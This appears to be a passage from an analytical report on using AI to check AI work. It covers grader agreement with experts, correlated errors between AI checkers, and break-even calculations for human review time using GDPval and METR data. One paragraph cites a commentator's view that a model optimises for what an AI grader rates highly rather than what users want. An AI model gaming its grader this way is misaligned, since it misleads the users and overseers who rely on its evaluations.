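OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment. It compared a model's deliverable with a professional's and picked a winner or called a tie. Its agreement with human experts was 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. The scoring gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. This makes the five-point gap larger than it looks. But the experts' score also shows that qualified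 people often disagree about the same work.

The grader also had no internet access and could run only one programming language. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because of limits like these, and it doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Small errors in documents that look right

An AI judge can also struggle when it is given the correct version. Laban and colleagues checked whether a general method could replace their specialised scoring programs for DELEGATE-52, the test in which models edit a document and then undo the edit. GPT-5.4 rated 9,851 results from 0 to 100 on how well the restored document's meaning matched the original.

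The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the programs' scores was 0.63. Some of that came from easy cases, such as documents that had lost most of their text. When the researchers kept only documents within 20% of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the judge's ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in the scores (0.47² ≈ 0.22). Simple measures of overlapping text reached a correlation of about 0.40.

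The AI judge tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. For example, a contract with a zero missing from one liability cap is almost identical to the correct version, so a judge asked for an overall rating could easily score it too high. Asking the judge to list every changed figure might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Laban and colleagues found it easier to have a model judge whether an edit had been attempted than whether it was correct. An office could likewise use an AI checker to confirm that a summary covers every topic in the instruction, while a person checks that the important amounts are right.

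### Work with no answer key

Some work has no correct version to compare it with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

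Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50% expected from guessing. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. On 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

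The test may underestimate what models can do. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had written very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

Models do far better at research when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that a failed experiment gives a model evidence that its idea was wrong, while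 a model that only writes a proposal gets no such evidence.

Tools can also help models judge work. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten models assess 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured tools were the most effective single addition. They raised the scores of Fable 5 and three Qwen models from roughly 20–33 to 47–52, but this only improved their grade from E to D.

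### Why a second check can add little

Two checkers catch many more errors than one if they miss different things. AI checkers often miss the same things as the model that did the work, because they have similar training, similar trouble with software, or the same incomplete files.

Suppose 100 contract summaries each contain one serious mistake. In 60 of them, it is a slip, such as a lost zero, and an AI checker catches 90% of these. In the other 40, the total is wrong because the model's files didn't show that the company had already paid for 2026. The checker has the same files and catches only 10% of these mistakes. It therefore misses six slips and 36 wrong totals, or 42 mistakes in all.

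A second checker that missed a random 42% of the remaining mistakes would leave about 18. But if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the first, the number left is:

60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² = 33

A third such checker would only reduce the number of mistakes left to 29. Suppose a procurement manager does the second check instead and catches half of each kind of mistake, leaving 21. She catches fewer mistakes overall than the AI (50% compared with 58%), but she is more useful as the second checker because she knows things that weren't in the files.

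Using a model from another developer may remove some shared weaknesses. OpenAI's grader, which ran on GPT-5, came closest to matching the agreement between human experts on other companies' models, and did worse when grading capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Another developer's model would still lack information about the 2026 payment, so giving the checker the payment records would probably help more than changing the model.

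A critic loop can also leave the remaining errors concentrated in the critic's blind spots, because each round removes only the faults that the critic can detect. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason not to let the critic that guided the revisions also approve the result.

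An AI critic's objections are easier to use than its approval. If it flags a missing Schedule 3, the manager can confirm the omission in seconds. If it reports no problems, she has nothing specific to verify, and she may read the summary less carefully because the critic has already checked it.

### Checks that follow fixed rules

Automated checks are strongest when a program can apply a clear rule, because polished writing has no effect on the result:

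| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs |
| Recalculation | The total follows from the figures | Whether they are the right figures |
| Citation lookup | The cited case or paper exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |

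In a formal proof, a person or a model writes each step in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that the step is valid. An invalid proof fails the check, no matter how unreliable the model is. Few office documents allow anything this strict, but most contain parts that a program can check. Looking up every citation would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, and a spreadsheet can add up a payment table instantly.

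Laban and colleagues had to write a separate scoring program for each domain in DELEGATE-52. The programs are free to run, whereas the team put the cost of the GPT-5.4 judge at about $4 per 1,000 ratings. The researchers tested the programs by removing parts of a document and confirming that the score fell in proportion. But a program can't detect errors in anything it wasn't designed to read. A recipe checker that reads only ingredients, steps and tips would miss a wrong oven temperature in the title.

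A model can write these programs, which may be a better use of it than asking for its opinion. The procurement manager could have it write a program that extracts the amounts from all 60 contracts and recalculates the totals, then review that one program instead of every sum. But she should specify the rule herself. If the model wrongly included 2026 in its summary, a program it writes from the same instruction will probably include 2026 too, so the two totals will agree.

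### What firms are doing

Some UK business leaders already use one AI to check another's output, even though they know that AI makes mistakes, according to GWI research described in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). AI is an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders, and 56% have made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. The consequences included delayed decisions and customer complaints. These figures cover AI use in general, so they don't show whether cross-checking prevents bad decisions or only makes leaders more comfortable with them.

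In software development, Anthropic's coding agent now uses an automated check in place of most requests for human approval. The check decides whether an action may go ahead, which is a narrower question than whether a finished report is right.

A firm can test an AI checker the same way it tests a human reviewer, by planting errors and counting how many the checker catches. The firm would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model that does the work. The Center's judge matched people on the older systems and became badly wrong only when the work improved.

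## When AI work with human review saves time

An accurate review can take so long that using the model saves no time. Suppose an auditor would need seven hours to write a memo herself. She spends 15 minutes instructing a model and waiting for its draft, then 90 minutes reviewing it. She has spent a quarter of the seven hours by the time she knows whether she can use the memo.

### The break-even acceptance rate

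Whether she saves time depends on four quantities:

- *H* = the time to do the task by hand
- *M* = the time to instruct the model and wait
- *R* = the time to review the output
- *w* = the acceptance rate, or share of outputs usable as they are

If she tries the model once and writes the rejected memos by hand, her average time per memo is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

This is less than *H* when

*w* > (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*

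For the auditor, *H* is 420 minutes and *M* + *R* is 105, so she saves time if she can accept more than 25% of the memos:

| Acceptance rate | Average time per memo | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 525 minutes | 105 minutes longer |
| 25% | 420 minutes | The same |
| 50% | 315 minutes | 105 minutes shorter |
| 100% | 105 minutes | 315 minutes shorter |

A model can therefore be worth using even if she rejects most of its work. But even a perfect model would make her only four times as fast, because she would still spend 105 minutes on every memo. The waiting time in *M* matters less if she can do something else while the model runs.

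### Repairs, further attempts and escaped errors

She can often repair a rejected memo instead of starting again. If *F* is the average time to repair one, including the second check, her average time per memo becomes *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*F*. With *F* at 210 minutes, she needs an average of 315 minutes per memo even if every memo needs repair. A model can therefore save time on tasks it never finishes by itself, such as those in Epoch AI's tests, where no model met the standard for employees.

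Repairs can also take longer than the original task. If repairing a bad memo takes 600 minutes, the auditor needs an acceptance rate of about 48% to break even. She would do better to throw such a memo away, but she may not realise how bad it is until she has spent hours on it.

She could also ask the model to try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a second attempt saves time on average whenever the first one did, and with unlimited attempts her average time is (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*. At a 50% acceptance rate, that is 210 minutes instead of 315.

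Attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, though. Suppose the model always succeeds on half the memos and always fails on the other half. The acceptance rate is still 50%, but a second attempt never helps and raises her average time from 315 minutes to about 368. Retrying makes more sense after she has changed something, for example by attaching a missing file.

Finally, some errors escape review. If *e* is the share of memos with such an error and *L* is the average time it costs, the full condition is

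*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*F* + *eL* < *H* + *e*ₕ*L*

where *e*ₕ is the share of handwritten memos with an error of the same kind. At a 50% acceptance rate, with rejected memos done by hand, the auditor saves 105 minutes per memo. If an escaped error costs 40 hours, that saving disappears once errors escape about 4.4 percentage points more often than they did before.

Leaving out this term makes careless review look efficient. A reviewer who skims spends less time on each memo, which lowers *R*, and accepts more memos, which raises *w*.

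### What OpenAI calculated for GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 220 of the test's tasks. The professionals who supplied the tasks reported how long each took, an average of 404 minutes, and other experts checked these figures. Software recorded that expert graders took an average of 109 minutes when they first assessed a task. The researchers counted an AI deliverable as accepted if an expert rated it better than the professional's.

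They covered only four models, all from OpenAI:

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 finished a task in about four and a half minutes on average, 90 times as fast as a professional before counting review and rework. Including that time reduced the speed-up to 1.12 times and the cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18 times. GPT-4o made people slower because its win rate was far below the break-even rate of about 27%.

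Newer models win much more often. If the review and running times stayed as they were for GPT-5, one attempt with GPT-5.2 Pro, which won outright 60% of the time, would make a professional about 1.5 times as fast. With GPT-5.5, whose 84.9% rate includes ties, the professional would be 2.3 times as fast. A model that always won would raise this to only about 3.6 times, unless people reviewed its work faster. A professional who could accept none of the model's work, as in Epoch AI's tests, and redid it all by hand would take 28% longer than without a model.

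These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. *M* includes the model's running time but not the time to write the instruction. Adding half an hour for writing it would cut GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 times to 1.04. On the other hand, graders compared at least two deliverables, and checking one should be quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time that offices already spend reviewing people's work, and they expect reviewers to get faster with practice.

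The standard for accepting work affects the time saved as much as the choice of model does. Other experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. They judged the model's version better in about 23% of ratings, weaker but usable in about 48%, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. If usable work counts as accepted, GPT-5's acceptance rate rises from 39% to about 82% and its speed-up to 2.2 times, almost the same as GPT-5.5's under the stricter standard.

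The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, or just under 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes and each one they missed caused a loss of 100 hours, the average loss would be about 55 minutes per task, more than the 44 minutes saved by one attempt with GPT-5.

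### Timing experienced programmers

GDPval's speed-ups are calculated from averages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead timed people doing their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes a colleague requested in review.

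Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, attributes the slowdown largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The break-even condition suggests why that time was so hard to recover. People who know a project well can do a task quickly by hand, so they need a higher acceptance rate for AI to save them time. These projects also had very high standards, which probably lowered the actual acceptance rate. Becker and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

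METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had problems because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

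The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks for which AI would save the most time. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developers apparently had some sense of which tasks AI would speed up, even if they overestimated by how much.

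*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, to avoid the problem of people choosing their own. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. It does suggest that the results from early 2025 are a poor guide to current models, at least on a task where people can check progress by running the program.

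### More code, but little more software

AI can save one person time while the organisation gains almost nothing, if someone else has to check the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of about 300 million events such as code changes and meetings.

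After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The number of coding issues that firms resolved hardly changed, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that each issue had become bigger.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process.

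These are gains in output per firm or developer, so they don't measure how long it takes to review a single piece of work. But they show that the break-even condition can mislead a manager when reviewers have no spare hours, because drafts then wait in a queue and producing them faster only makes the queue longer.

*AI Debt* argues that companies should measure time savings across a whole workflow, because the person who has to deal with unverified AI work is often not the one who generated it. If a manager saves three hours by sending out an unchecked report, but five colleagues each spend 45 minutes making sense of it, the company loses 45 minutes overall.

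### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy needed to check whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), she traces it to a problem the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which an automated system does the work and in practice makes the decisions, but a person remains responsible for the result and has to regain control over it.

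Review is burdensome partly because a reviewer starts out knowing less about the work than its author does. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read.

Reviewers also have trouble knowing when to stop. Unlike the writer of a memo, who can usually tell when it is good enough, a reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. In principle, she should stop when another check would take more time than it would save on average. Suppose a procurement manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a contract summary contains a mistake that would take five hours to fix. Each ten-minute check has an even chance of finding the mistake if there is one. The first check saves 15 minutes on average (0.10 × 0.5 × 300), so it is worth doing. If she finds nothing, the chance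 of a mistake falls to about 5%. She should then stop, because a second ten-minute check would save only about eight minutes.

If she had started from a 20% chance of a mistake, she should have checked twice. In practice she doesn't know how likely a mistake is or how good her checks are. If she finds nothing, the summary may be correct, or she may have looked in the wrong place.

When a reviewer finds an error, she has to correct it and check again. Feigh reports that people are less likely to fix a mistake when the fix takes more work. Checking and finding no errors can also feel like wasted effort, which makes the next check easier to skip.

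Deadlines can also make review less thorough. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied AI use at hackathons, where teams build software against the clock. Some participants preferred to review code in small pieces but accepted bigger, less scrutinised ones when time ran short. A company that measures review time under deadline pressure may therefore record much less time than the work needed.

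Feigh doesn't claim that checking always cancels the gains. She writes that the studies "do not establish that there is a universal verification 'tax'". The news site Futurism covered her article in Wilkins' *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), whose full headline says that errors are erasing any productivity gains. Neither Feigh's evidence nor GDPval's figures for models better than GPT-4o support that claim.

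### What workers say about fixing AI output

Most figures on correction time in ordinary offices come from surveys, often by companies with something to sell.

In January 2026, the outsourcing company Connext Global surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, nearly half said that when AI output needs correcting, fixing it takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it takes longer. In the break-even condition, this means *F* is at least as large as *H* for well over half of them. But the question covered only output that needed correcting, so the answers don't show whether AI saves these people time overall. HR Dive also mentions a report from the software company Workday that found rework and low-quality output offset almost 40% of the apparent gains, which would still leave about 60%.

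Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company information, surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in December and January, half of them in the US and the rest in the UK and Australia, HR Dive reports. They said AI saves them about 11 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* adds that they spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", including 2.3 hours giving AI the context it lacks and 2.2 hours supervising its output. If the 11 hours don't already allow for this, the real saving is about 4.6 hours. Glean has an interest in the finding because it sells a way to give AI the missing context.

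Survey results also change as people repeat them. Glean reported that 13% of respondents said AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance. Newport's *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken* gives 13% as the share who reported any improvement, which is a much bleaker result.

Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reports a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers at organisations that use generative AI. The design software company Figma commissioned the survey. Among the decision-makers, 59% called fixing AI output one of the most time-consuming parts of their job. About 27% of the professionals and 28% of the decision-makers said their organisation shares AI-generated work with customers and colleagues without checking it first. Respondents were describing their organisations,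 so these figures don't measure what share of documents went unchecked.

Some call such material "workslop", which Tate and Yang define as content that seems professional but is of uncertain quality. A recipient can't always tell whether a bad report came from a model or a hurried colleague, so surveys of how much workslop people receive partly measure their suspicions.

A more basic problem is that people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial had just done the work both ways, and their estimates were still wrong by about 40 percentage points. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked AI users how much time they saved and how much more they produced, and found a correlation of 0.008 between the answers, which is practically zero. Some users may have spent the saved time on other things, and some may have misjudged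 one or both figures.

People also take on different work when AI makes it faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. Epoch AI makes the same point about code that would not have been worth writing by hand. This change in tasks also affects an exploratory study in which METR (2026) had a model estimate, from records of coding sessions, how long seven of its staff would have needed without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times.

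### Whether the costs will fall

Review may take less time as models improve and people learn where to look. Better models produce more work that reviewers accept and less that they have to repair. The gap between METR's two trials suggests this too, though the numbers are uncertain. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that researchers who study coding tools expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks as well.

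The acceptance rate will probably rise, but review time may not fall as fast. With GPT-5.5's win rate and GDPval's times, a task takes about 175 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. Making every deliverable acceptable would save another 61 minutes, and halving the review time would save about 55. Reviewers get faster with experience mainly when a model's mistakes are predictable. An organisation could also reduce review in stages, but it would then have to count the errors that go uncaught.

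### Where checking is quicker than doing

Frey expects AI to speed up work where errors are cheap and outputs are easy to test, and the bottleneck to move to checking where they aren't. Some tasks are clearly on one side or the other:

| Task | How to check it | Time compared with doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a slow program run faster | Run both versions and compare the results | Much shorter |
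| Find the liability cap in a long contract | Open the clause that the model cites | Much shorter |
| Turn a spreadsheet into a chart | Compare the labels and a few points | Shorter |
| Summarise 40 sources | Read the passages behind each claim and look for omissions | Often nearly as long |
| Recommend whether to accept a supplier's terms | Work through the decision independently | About as long |

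Some claims in an output can be quick to check while others are slow. Suppose an auditor needs 15 minutes to read each of 40 contracts, or ten hours in total, and an agent lists six that give the customer a right of return. If the agent cites the clauses, she can confirm all six in 12 minutes. To be sure that it missed none, she would have to read the other 34, which takes eight and a half hours. The first check takes about 2% of the time the job takes by hand, but both together take 87%, so if she does both, the agent would have to be right almost every time to be worth using. If she can accept some risk of missing a contract, she could instead search the 34 for words such as "return" and "refund" and read a few in full.

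It also matters whether the reviewer could have done the work herself. A model can help someone produce an analysis she isn't able to judge, in which case *R* may have to include an expert's time.

A slow check is easier to justify when many people will use the result. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which examined AI-generated study materials on a university course, recommends that a named tutor check the materials before release instead of leaving the checking to students. If the tutor takes three hours and 300 students use the material, that is 36 seconds of checking per student. The paper also advises course teams to include this work in staff workloads and to log the time spent and changes made on each item, so that they notice any decline in checking before it affects students.
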